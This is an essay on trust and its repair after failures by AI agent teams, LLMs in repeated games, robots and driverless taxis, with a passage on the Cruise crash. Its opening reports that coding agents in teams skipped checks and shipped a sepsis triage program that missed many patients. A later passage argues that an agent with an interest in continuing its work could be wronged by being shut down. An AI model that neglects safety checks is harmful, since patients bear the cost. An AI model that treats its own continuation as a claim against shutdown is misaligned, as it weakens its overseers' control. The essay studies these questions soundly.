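In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked five Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

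The teams' programs missed many more sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

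Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task. The researchers observed the behaviours but did not assign them, so the figure does not establish cause. On the news task, the behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

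Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the problem to diffusion of responsibility, with each coder finishing its own part and leaving the safety of the whole to someone else. Misplaced trust is not the obvious explanation, because the agents had no record of their teammates to rely on. This makes checking harder to use as a measure of trust, since an agent may skip a check because it considers a teammate reliable or because it does not consider checking its job. An agent that skipped a check risked its own survival in the escape game, whereas in the sepsis task it put patients at risk.

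Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. With Mythos Preview, this raised the share of cases caught by 84 percentage points over the ordinary team. A company that wants its agents to catch a teammate's failure should therefore assign a specific agent to look for it.

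### A simulated betrayal and repair

In the escape game, D stays on the team whatever it does, so every game brings new evidence about it. An agent that can choose its partners may never see such evidence, because it can stop working with a partner that failed.

Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, simulated this situation without a language model. Their agent uses active inference, which means it keeps a probabilistic model of the world and chooses actions based on the outcomes it expects. In each of 200 rounds, the agent picks one of four partners and invests up to 5 of its 10 points. If the partner cooperates, the agent earns half a point for each point invested. Otherwise, it loses the investment.

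The agent estimates how each partner tends to behave and separately tracks how accurate its predictions about that partner have been. The more accurate they have been, the more decisively it acts on them. The agent can be confident about a partner it does not trust, because a partner that always cheats is easy to predict.

One partner was disposed to cooperate for 80 rounds, hostile for the next 40, and disposed to cooperate again for the last 80. Shah and Pashea ran this sequence 20 times with each of five settings of the confidence mechanism and 20 times without it.

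| | Five settings with the mechanism | Without the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repair rounds spent with the former betrayer | 53–68% | 59% |
| Average delay before dealing with it again | 3.5–14.5 rounds | 12.4 rounds |
| Late payoff compared with before the betrayal | 99–106% | 104% |

These agents readily returned to the former betrayer, which an agent choosing at random would have picked a quarter of the time. They returned about as often without the confidence mechanism, which suggests that their forgiveness came mostly from ordinary belief updating. Agents that returned sooner did not always return more often. In the setting with the shortest delay, they spent 58 percent of the repair rounds with the former betrayer, while in the setting where they spent 68 percent, they took nearly twice as long to go back.

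The average delays understate how long agents took to return, because they leave out runs in which the agent never returned. In at least one setting, that was four of the 20 runs. The payoff figures are also weak evidence of repair. An agent that invested nothing would still earn 10 points a round, and the most it could earn is 12.5, so its payoff could never fall below 80 percent of the earlier level. It could also earn well with the other three partners.

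### Which language models forgave a defection

D's wrong answers in the escape game were competence failures. The repeated prisoner's dilemma tests how a model responds to something closer to bad faith, because defecting is a choice.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers added a sentence to the instructions mentioning that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 forgave the defection and returned to cooperation in the third round.

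Later models differed widely in how often they cooperated after a partner had exploited them. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which each round had a 10 percent chance of being the last. In the tournament where most players were language models, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after being exploited 63 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9 percent.

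Claude 3 Haiku was probably too forgiving. The tournament used the payoffs from the earlier examples, so a partner that defected once and then cooperated would have gained 2 points by defecting and lost only about 1.5 through Haiku's retaliation. Against GPT-4o mini, the same partner would have lost about 3.6. In a separate pair of tournaments, mostly against fixed strategies, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both forgave more often when the organisers kept adding a player that moved at random. This is sensible if more of the defections are accidental.

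Tests of 2026 models have produced conflicting results. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly in games of ten rounds. Ufeoshi and colleagues, whose work on apologies was discussed earlier, described a single past round to each model, let both players apologise and offer compensation, and asked for the next move.

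| Model | Cooperated after a defection, ten-round games | Cooperated after being exploited, single-round scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 96.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | – | 1.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both columns, and its rate of forgiveness rose from almost zero in the first setting to more than a third in the second, which included an apology and no long history of play. How forgiving a model is seems to depend heavily on the situation, which fits what happened when GPT-4 received one extra sentence.

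The figures hardly support Affonso's distinction between the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders and the Claude models as strict reciprocators. Tit for tat is a forgiving rule, and it also never cooperates right after a defection. Identifying a grudge requires seeing what a model does once its partner has started cooperating again, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4. The newest models also played only one game in each condition.

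Some models usually cooperated after being compensated, while others rarely did. When Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited a copy of itself and then paid compensation, the victim cooperated in all eight cases, compared with four of 22 when Gemini only apologised. Mistral Large 3 paid compensation every time, but its victim cooperated in only one of 30 cases. Because the models chose when to pay, these figures don't show that payment caused the cooperation.

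Results for one version of a model are also a poor guide to the next. Affonso found that overall cooperation fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o mini to 6 percent with GPT-5 mini, and rose from 8 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. A company that has tested how its agents treat a partner after a failure would need to repeat the test whenever it changes the agents' model.

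## Robots that make repeated mistakes and apologise

A company can rewrite its agents' instructions if they judge a teammate too harshly, but it has less control over how a warehouse worker reacts to a robot that keeps bringing the wrong box. The worker may resent the robot as well as doubt it. Researchers have therefore made robots fail on purpose and tested what a robot might say or do afterwards to regain people's trust.

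### Three wrong boxes

In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert gave 240 people a robot co-worker. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes the task, set in a simulated warehouse. The robot picks a box and shows it to the participant, who checks its serial number against a monitor and tells the robot whether to load it. The team earns a point for each correct box loaded and loses one for each wrong box. The robot picks the wrong box three times, and each time it tries to repair trust with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise.

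The table gives the words the robot used in *Having the Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), a smaller companion study with the same task. The last column gives Esterwood's account of how each repair is meant to work.

| Repair | What the robot said | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." | The person forgives |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." | The person blames something else |
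| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number." | The person understands what happened |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box." | The person looks ahead and forgets |

After three failures, none of the four ways of repairing trust (apologies, explanations, promises and denials) had fully restored participants' view of the robot's ability or integrity. Denials did worst, and the other three did about equally well.

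The experiment could not show that trust breaks for good at the third failure, although the title suggests that it does. As Esterwood acknowledges, the experiment measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the repairs may have been just as incomplete after the first failure.

Participants in the companion study reported their trust just before and just after each wrong box, which was the third, sixth and ninth of ten. Of the 100 participants, 20 saw each repair and 20 had a robot that failed and said nothing. The next table shows how much more trust people lost with the silent robot than with one that made no mistakes.

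| Failure | Extra loss of trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.08 | 0.55–1.62 |
| Second | 0.93 | 0.37–1.50 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0.37–1.63 |

The third failure reduced trust no more than the first. On average, attempts to repair trust made no significant difference after any of the failures, though groups of 20 are too small to reveal a modest effect. After the second failure, promises worked better on people who liked the idea of working with robots. The researchers also recorded any rise in trust as zero, so they could not have detected a repair that left people trusting the robot more than before.

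### Why the repairs fell short

The robot picked the wrong box three times in ten, so it did not deserve full trust. The reputation formula used earlier would give it a score of 0.67, compared with 0.92 for a robot that made no mistakes. If an apology had led participants to trust it as much as a robot that made no mistakes, they would have trusted it more than its record justified.

The robot's words also gave participants little reason to expect it to improve. The apology did not mention a cause, and the explanation only restated the mistake. By the third failure, the robot had already broken its promise twice. Participants could check the denial against the serial number on their monitor, so denying the mistake added an apparent integrity failure to the competence failure.

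*When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that the failures may have come too close together for trust to recover. In the companion study, the robot handled only two boxes correctly between failures. The researchers would have had to let it work properly for much longer after the last mistake to find out whether its co-workers would eventually forgive it.

Wadley's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* reports Esterwood's fear that people will not give an improved robot a chance to show that it has improved. Robert adds that workers who avoid a robot may perform worse themselves. The experiments don't test either concern, because the participants had to keep working with the robot. A robot that people avoid would be in the same position as the coding agent, which could not earn back points while it had no work.

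### Later evidence

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) also tested three failures, using a physical robot, in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*. Each of 54 people solved six tangram puzzles with the robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot worked properly in the first puzzle and failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It either froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or missed a piece and carried on with an empty gripper. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure, and the later failures made no significant further difference.

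This seems to conflict with the warehouse study, where each failure lowered trust by about another point. The results would be consistent if people regained some trust while the robot was working well and lost it again at the next failure. The tangram study would have missed any such recovery, because after the first puzzle it measured trust only when the robot had just failed.

Tabatabaei and colleagues also varied how the robot reacted. In one version it ignored the failure. In the second it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised, and asked the person to make any necessary fixes. In the third it named the fault, apologised, and corrected the fault if it had misplaced or missed a piece. After a misplaced or missed piece, people trusted the robot more if it admitted the problem, but the third version did not do significantly better than the second. After a freeze, the reaction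 made no significant difference, perhaps because the robot had already started moving again.

These admissions were more informative than the warehouse robot's apologies. A robot that carries on with an empty gripper needs constant watching, whereas one that notices its mistakes can call for help. People who trusted the second robot more were probably responding to its apparent ability to notice mistakes as well as to its politeness.

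The study found no significant difference in trust between a robot that repeated one kind of failure and one that failed in three different ways, although its summary states that trust fell less when the failure was repeated. The only significant difference was in how intelligent the robot seemed after the second failure.

Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. Developers should therefore not let a robot promise that a repair has worked unless they are sure it has.

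Esterwood and Robert have since combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared some form of repair with none. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best but that the overall effect was small. Esterwood considers it too small to matter in practice and concludes that the field needs a different approach. A small effect would be desirable if most of the robots had only talked about their failures. It would be more worrying if people responded just as little to a robot whose developer had fixed it, but an average over repair strategies does not show whether they do.

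### Failures from error and from choice

The warehouse robot brought the wrong box by mistake. A robot can also do harm by choosing one goal over another, such as taking a dangerous route to save time. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared people's reactions to these two kinds of failure.

Forty-four students went on simulated military missions, following a partner who was supposed to detect explosives. Half had a human partner and half a four-legged robot, both shown on screen as virtual characters. Partway through each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead, which did no damage but was meant to startle the student. On one mission, the partner then admitted that it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.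 In both cases it acknowledged having exposed the student to danger.

Students rated their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5. The table combines the human and robot partners.

| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error:** ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Choice:** ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
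| Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed an error, its benevolence and integrity ratings returned almost to their starting levels. When it said it had made a choice, its benevolence rating fell even further than it had after the explosion. Both explanations partly restored its ability rating.

Every partner gave some explanation, so part of the recovery in trust may have come from walking on without another explosion. That cannot explain the difference between the two missions, but the wording of the explanations might. The partner that had made an error said "I failed", while the one that had made a choice defended its decision. A partner that expressed regret for its choice might have regained more trust.

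The students raised their ratings of the partner's ability again after the error, which is odd because they had been given a reason to expect another failure. A weak sensor will still be weak on the next mission. Some students separated the partner from its equipment and blamed only the sensor. This makes sense for a soldier, who can pick up a better detector, but a robot with a weak sensor is worse at finding explosives until someone replaces the part.

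The choice was arguably easier to correct. If a robot prioritises speed over safety, its operator may be able to reverse that priority with a single instruction. But the students could not speak to their partner, and they had just learned that it would put the mission before their safety.

Kox and colleagues expected people to judge the robot's errors more harshly than a human's and its choices less harshly, but they found no significant difference. With 22 people in each group, they could have missed a small difference. The human and the robot were also both virtual characters, so they may have seemed more alike than a soldier and a machine would in the field.

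Students also said whether they would take the partner on another mission. For the robot, the average was 3.2 after the error and 2.5 after the choice, but neither the explanation nor the type of partner significantly affected these answers. The students' opinion of their partner's motives changed more clearly than their willingness to depend on it.

### Early and severe errors

In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues varied how serious a robot's errors were and when they happened. They analysed answers from 154 people who had used an interactive storyboard about living with a household robot called Jace. One group saw Jace perform ten tasks perfectly. For the other four groups, Jace made errors in the first three tasks and the last three. These ranged from small errors, such as leaving a drink out of reach, to severe ones, such as charging a phone in a toaster or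 bringing a dishwasher tablet instead of paracetamol.

Finally, a fire broke out in the imaginary kitchen, and participants chose whether to leave it to Jace, fight it with Jace, fight it alone, or get out and call the fire brigade. Those who had seen Jace make no errors were more likely than the others to leave the fire to it. Those who had seen severe errors at both the beginning and the end were more likely to refuse its help.

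One of Jace's severe errors was to tell a visitor something the user had said in confidence, which most people would regard as a betrayal. Someone who refused Jace's help after seeing this error might have been reacting to bad faith as well as to danger.

Rossi and colleagues also conclude that errors did more damage early in the interaction. To examine timing further, they had six people visit a physical robot in a real house twice a week for three weeks. Three of them saw severe errors on the first day and three on the last. Groups of three are too small to do more than suggest a pattern.

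The conclusion is still plausible, because a new robot has no record to set against a failure. Under the reputation formula, a failure on its first job lowers its score from 0.50 to 0.33, while a failure after seven successes lowers it from 0.89 to 0.80. It may therefore be fair for people to react more strongly to the early failure. But they may then be too slow to change their minds, which is a good reason for a developer to fix a robot's worst faults before anyone interacts with it.

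### Following a robot that has just failed

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged an emergency. First, 26 people each followed a guide robot through a building, and half of them saw it perform badly. Minutes later, artificial smoke filled the corridor and a fire alarm sounded. All 26 followed the robot's directions, including the 13 who had seen it fail.

With only thirteen people, the result is compatible with as many as one person in five refusing, but it is very different from the refusals in the storyboard. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 experiment, still maintains in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) that people tend to rely on robots in evacuations when they should not.

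One difference is that the warehouse and tangram studies asked people what they thought of the robot, while the evacuation study recorded what people did. A person in a smoky corridor may think poorly of the robot but follow it anyway because they have no better idea where to go. The storyboard study offered the fire brigade as an option, and participants could consider it in safety.

The failures also differed. Jace made six severe errors in ten tasks, whereas the guide robot had performed poorly on one short walk. Some people may have thought that its earlier trouble was unrelated to finding an exit, or that whoever put it in the building had prepared it for a fire. Those who thought the latter were trusting the building's managers, and one bad walk gave them little reason to stop.

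The same person could be unforgiving of a robot's mistakes in a questionnaire and still trust it too much in a fire. To test whether people follow a faulty robot because they trust it or because they see no alternative, researchers could repeat the evacuation with the same robot and give half the participants a clear view of an exit sign. If those participants left by the marked exit, the others probably followed the robot for lack of an alternative. If they followed the robot despite seeing the sign, overtrust would be the more likely explanation.

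Robots can make overtrust worse by explaining themselves. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an evacuation in which the robot pointed one way and the crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it gave a reason. That can save lives, or endanger them if the robot is wrong. Most research on trust repair counts any increase in trust as a success. A better test would have a repaired robot and a faulty one offer the same explanation, and measure whether people could still tell which to trust.

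### Whether a machine can be forgiven

Participants in these studies could raise their ratings of a robot, but it is less clear that they could forgive it. The philosopher Michael Nagenborg argued in 2020 that people can forgive a robot only if they hold it responsible. If nobody can reasonably blame the warehouse robot for bringing the wrong box, people have no blame to give up and so cannot forgive it, even if it apologises.

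P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) helps to explain why responsibility matters. If someone treads on another person's hand, it hurts just as much by accident as out of contempt, but only contempt gives the victim reason for resentment. Strawson argues that resentment is a response to the attitudes people show towards one another. Someone who asks for forgiveness admits to having had an attitude that the victim could properly resent, and disowns it. We often take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards people who cannot take part in such an exchange, such as very young children. We manage, treat or train them without resenting what they do.

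The objective attitude seems right for the warehouse robot. Its apology is worded as an admission, but it has nothing to disown, because it didn't choose the wrong box out of contempt or carelessness. The same is true in the case of the weak sensor. The robot that chose the faster route is a harder case, since it did put the mission ahead of the student's safety. It is disputed whether this was the robot's own attitude or a priority that someone had programmed into it.

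Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance leads to a similar conclusion. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could set their clocks by his daily walk and so relied on his habits rather than his goodwill towards them. A worker who expects the robot to bring the right box relies on it in the same way. If Baier is right, the worker has no betrayal to forgive when the robot brings the wrong one.

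People do not always react as these arguments recommend. The students in the military simulation lowered their ratings of the robot's benevolence just as they did the human's. In a larger version of the warehouse experiment, with 400 participants, apologies and denials worked better on people who believed that the robot could have feelings. These results show that people can treat a robot as if it had goodwill, but not that it has any. If an apology works only because someone wrongly believes the robot feels remorse, a designer who gives the robot a sadder voice is restoring trust by deception.

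One way to keep the word "forgiveness" is to use it as computer scientists do, to mean restored reliance. This gives the worker something to check, such as whether the robot's last hundred boxes were correct. But it leaves out what Nagenborg and Strawson were discussing. A mechanic who puts a repaired lift back into service relies on it again, but few people would say the mechanic has forgiven it.

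Another way is to direct the forgiveness at the robot's developers. Kox and colleagues point out that a robot's choices reflect its developers' preferences. If the robot took the dangerous route because its developers valued speed over the safety of the person following it, that person can resent the developers, and can forgive them if they admit it and change the design. This fits cases in which somebody made a bad decision or cut a corner, but it fits less well when the robot learned its behaviour and nobody could have foreseen the result. The developers may then have an excuse, and the injured person may have nobody to forgive.

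A robot that apologises in the first person makes it harder to see who is responsible for its mistakes. "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" suggests that the robot is at fault and has a duty to correct the fault, when the worker may have a legitimate complaint against the company that sold the robot. If the company sent a message giving the cause of the fault and the date of the repair, the worker would know whom to hold responsible and what to check.

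### If an agent had interests or understood blame

Having interests and understanding blame are different abilities that would change different parts of the argument. An agent has interests if things can go well or badly for it, and understands blame if it can recognise a complaint as justified and change its conduct for that reason.

Interests alone would not make forgiveness appropriate. A dog has interests, and its owner can be cruel to it, but the owner can train it not to steal food without needing it to accept that stealing was wrong. A robot with interests would deserve some consideration in how people treated it, but having interests would not make it answerable for the wrong box.

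An agent that understood blame would come closer to what Strawson required. If it could see why the student resented being led into danger, and gave more weight to safety from then on because it accepted the complaint, it would be doing both things that a request for forgiveness involves. It would then make sense for the student either to forgive it or to refuse.

It would be hard to know whether an agent had this ability. A language model can write a thoughtful admission of fault even if nothing inside the model corresponds to the words. Its later conduct would be better evidence, particularly in situations that differ from the one that led to the complaint and where it has no reason to think anyone is watching. An agent that had only learned to avoid one route would still take other dangerous shortcuts.

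An agent might also understand blame without having any interests. It could accept a complaint and act on it, but nothing it gave up in making amends would be a loss to it. In the evolutionary models, apologies supported cooperation only when the offender lost enough by making them. The agent's apology would not meet that condition, so its victims would have to judge its sincerity entirely by what it did next.

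### Trusting someone to make them trustworthy

All the rules considered so far restore trust after the trustee has improved. *The Ethics of Trust* (1960), by H. J. N. Horsburgh, describes "therapeutic trust", which a person gives before the other party has improved, in the hope of making them more trustworthy. Horsburgh thought that we sometimes ought to trust someone further than their record warrants, because trust can give people moral support. The ETHICAA project cited Horsburgh's work when it treated forgiveness as a value.

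In an example from the philosopher Richard Holton, a shopkeeper discovers that a new employee has a conviction for petty theft, and leaves the employee in charge of the till anyway. The shopkeeper may doubt that the money is safe, so this trust is a decision more than a belief. It works if the employee notices the trust, cares about deserving it, and stays honest partly for that reason. The trust may well stop working if the employee finds out that the shopkeeper secretly counts the money every hour.

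The warehouse robot meets none of these conditions. It doesn't notice whether anyone is checking its boxes, and leaving it unsupervised will not help it read serial numbers more accurately. A robot that learns from experience might improve if people gave it more work, but the improvement would come from practice rather than from being trusted. It could learn at least as much under supervision, where someone could correct it.

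Language-model agents are a less clear case because they respond to what people tell them. In the sepsis experiment, making one agent responsible for the whole system's safety greatly increased the number of cases the team caught. This resembles an employee rising to a responsibility, but the agent's different instructions and its power to change any file could explain the improvement without any wish to deserve trust. An experimenter could test the effect of trust by giving two groups of agents the same duties and powers, and telling only one group that their operator trusted them despite an earlier failure. If that group then worked more carefully, trust would have had a therapeutic effect of some kind, although the agents could become more careful without the statement of trust meaning anything to them.

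Therapeutic trust applies more naturally to a robot's developers than to the robot itself. Keeping a young company's robot after a bad first month may encourage the company's engineers to justify the customer's confidence, but it may also teach them that bad work has no consequences. The effect depends largely on whether the company cares about its customers' good opinion or only about keeping their business.

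Giving this kind of trust can put other people at risk. The shopkeeper who leaves a thief with the till risks the shop's own money, but a warehouse manager who lets an unreliable robot carry heavy loads above other people's heads risks their safety, and their consent would matter more than the manager's good intentions.

### Whether distrust can wrong a machine

Distrust can wrong a person. Suppose a manager searches one honest employee's bag every evening because of a rumour. The search insults someone who has done nothing to deserve it, and it may prevent them from being promoted. Horsburgh also argues that distrust can deprive people of support they need to become better.

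None of this applies to a robot that has no interests and cannot understand an insult. Its co-worker can refuse to work with it for a bad reason, or for no reason, without wronging it. The refusal may still wrong other people. A colleague may have to lift the boxes instead, a developer may lose a contract although the product is sound, and people who depend on the robot's work may suffer.

If an agent had interests, unjustified distrust might wrong it. For example, if it had an interest in continuing its work, a company that shut it down because a different model from the same developer had failed would harm it on weak evidence. But distrust can harm someone without wronging them. A shopkeeper does not wrong an employee who has stolen three times by taking them off the till, even if the employee suffers. Likewise, an agent with interests could have no complaint about losing a job it had repeatedly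 done badly, provided that the company had looked at its record and the work was important enough to justify the loss.

Such an agent might have a stronger complaint about a permanent ban. If its developers had fixed the fault and the company refused to look at the evidence, the company would be treating the agent worse than its current behaviour justified. With today's warehouse robots, the developers can make the same complaint on their own behalf.

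## Driverless taxis after a serious crash

A pedestrian who distrusts driverless cars cannot choose which cars drive past her, so public agencies decide for her when they grant, suspend and restore permits. The agencies have to trust the software and also the company that runs the cars, because most of what they know about the software comes from the company. In October 2023, Cruise, a driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors, and its software both failed the agencies within a day.

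### The crash and what Cruise left out

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The car steered right and braked hard, but ran her over before it stopped. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023).

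This was a competence failure. Pulling over is often sensible after a collision, and the car had not detected that anyone was underneath it.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission, found that more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and answer questions, so they did not mention the dragging themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

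The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, received a copy of the full video that day. But Cruise left the dragging out of its written report, and left it out again eight days later. The utilities commission, which had heard by telephone only that the car stopped on impact, did not receive the full video until 19 October.

The evidence about Cruise's intentions is mixed. Quinn Emanuel found no deliberate deception, and Cruise's employees say they showed the full video to San Francisco's police and fire departments and discussed the dragging with them. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise later accepted responsibility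 for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Even if Cruise didn't intend to deceive the regulators, it broke a duty of honesty, because they had required a full description and did not get one.

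### Which failure the regulators punished

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives both failures as grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, and the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, so it discovered what the car had done and what Cruise had left out at the same time, and we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

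Cruise's earlier history suggests the regulators could forgive a competence failure fairly quickly. After a collision in early 2023, the company recalled 300 driving systems that could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles such as buses. It had updated them all by 25 March, according to NHTSA. That August, the utilities commission's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service in Autonomous Vehicle Passenger* (CPUC, 2023) let Cruise expand its driverless service.

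The financial penalties after the October crash all concerned what Cruise had reported.

| Authority | Penalty | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | Collision reports |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Two years of oversight, which NHTSA could extend by one |
| US Attorney's Office, November 2024 | $500,000 | A three-year agreement, with prosecution if Cruise broke it |

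The commission fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information, the maximum according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered to pay $75,000. NHTSA accepted a recall of 950 driving systems for the software fault and imposed no fine. It closed its investigation of the fault in January 2025, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had gone out of business and that its software was no longer in use on public roads.

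No regulator had permanently banned Cruise. The DMV's suspension had no set end date, but the agency told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and let it keep testing with a safety driver. Cruise returned to the roads with safety drivers in 2024, starting in Phoenix. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

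The regulators followed a forgiving rule, but satisfying it through good conduct took longer than Cruise's owner, General Motors, was willing to wait. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was tiny compared with the billions General Motors had spent on Cruise. The months without driverless service probably cost far more than the fines. A regulator that wants to give a company a real chance to recover has to consider how long the company can survive on probation, although it has no duty to speed up a safety review to please an investor.

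### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo kept its taxis running through several recalls. One was for cars that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on before the lights went off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a software release from August 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it now classed some cars waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking it.

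Waymo found the cause in October and had updated all 3,067 affected systems by 17 November, before it filed the recall in December. It reported no collisions, but its cars kept passing school buses. By January, Austin's school district had recorded 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026), and districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were arriving at or leaving school. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, had asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply.

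At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November update might not have prevented this violation even if it worked as Waymo intended.

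In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after the repair. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the repair made no difference. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while nearly a year passed between the repair and the inquiry. Even if the repair had halved the rate of violations, most of them could still have happened afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept the total confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

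For other faults, Waymo stopped its cars from doing the task they did badly. When some drove into closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a repair and continued normal service on surface streets, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The school districts wanted a similar restriction based on time of day. This would have cost Waymo some fares but protected children while engineers checked whether the repair had worked.

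Waymo may have kept its permits because it was more open than Cruise. When one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day. But the child had minor injuries and Waymo's school-bus violations injured nobody, whereas the woman in Cruise's San Francisco crash was seriously hurt. Two companies are too few to show how much of the difference in treatment was due to honesty and how much to severity.

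### How many miles it takes

Regulators who want to know whether a fleet is safe enough could simply wait and count deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how long this would take. They used the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has that same rate, R, its chance of driving n miles without a death is approximately e^(−Rn). To show with 95 percent confidence that the fleet is no worse, that chance has to be down to 5 percent:

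**n = −ln(0.05) ÷ R = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles**

Each death raises the requirement. The table applies the same method to fleets with one or two deaths. Its last column assumes a fleet drives two million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in October 2025 according to NHTSA.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show the fleet is no worse | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
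| 0 | 275 million | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 435 million | 4.2 years |
| 2 | 578 million | 5.6 years |

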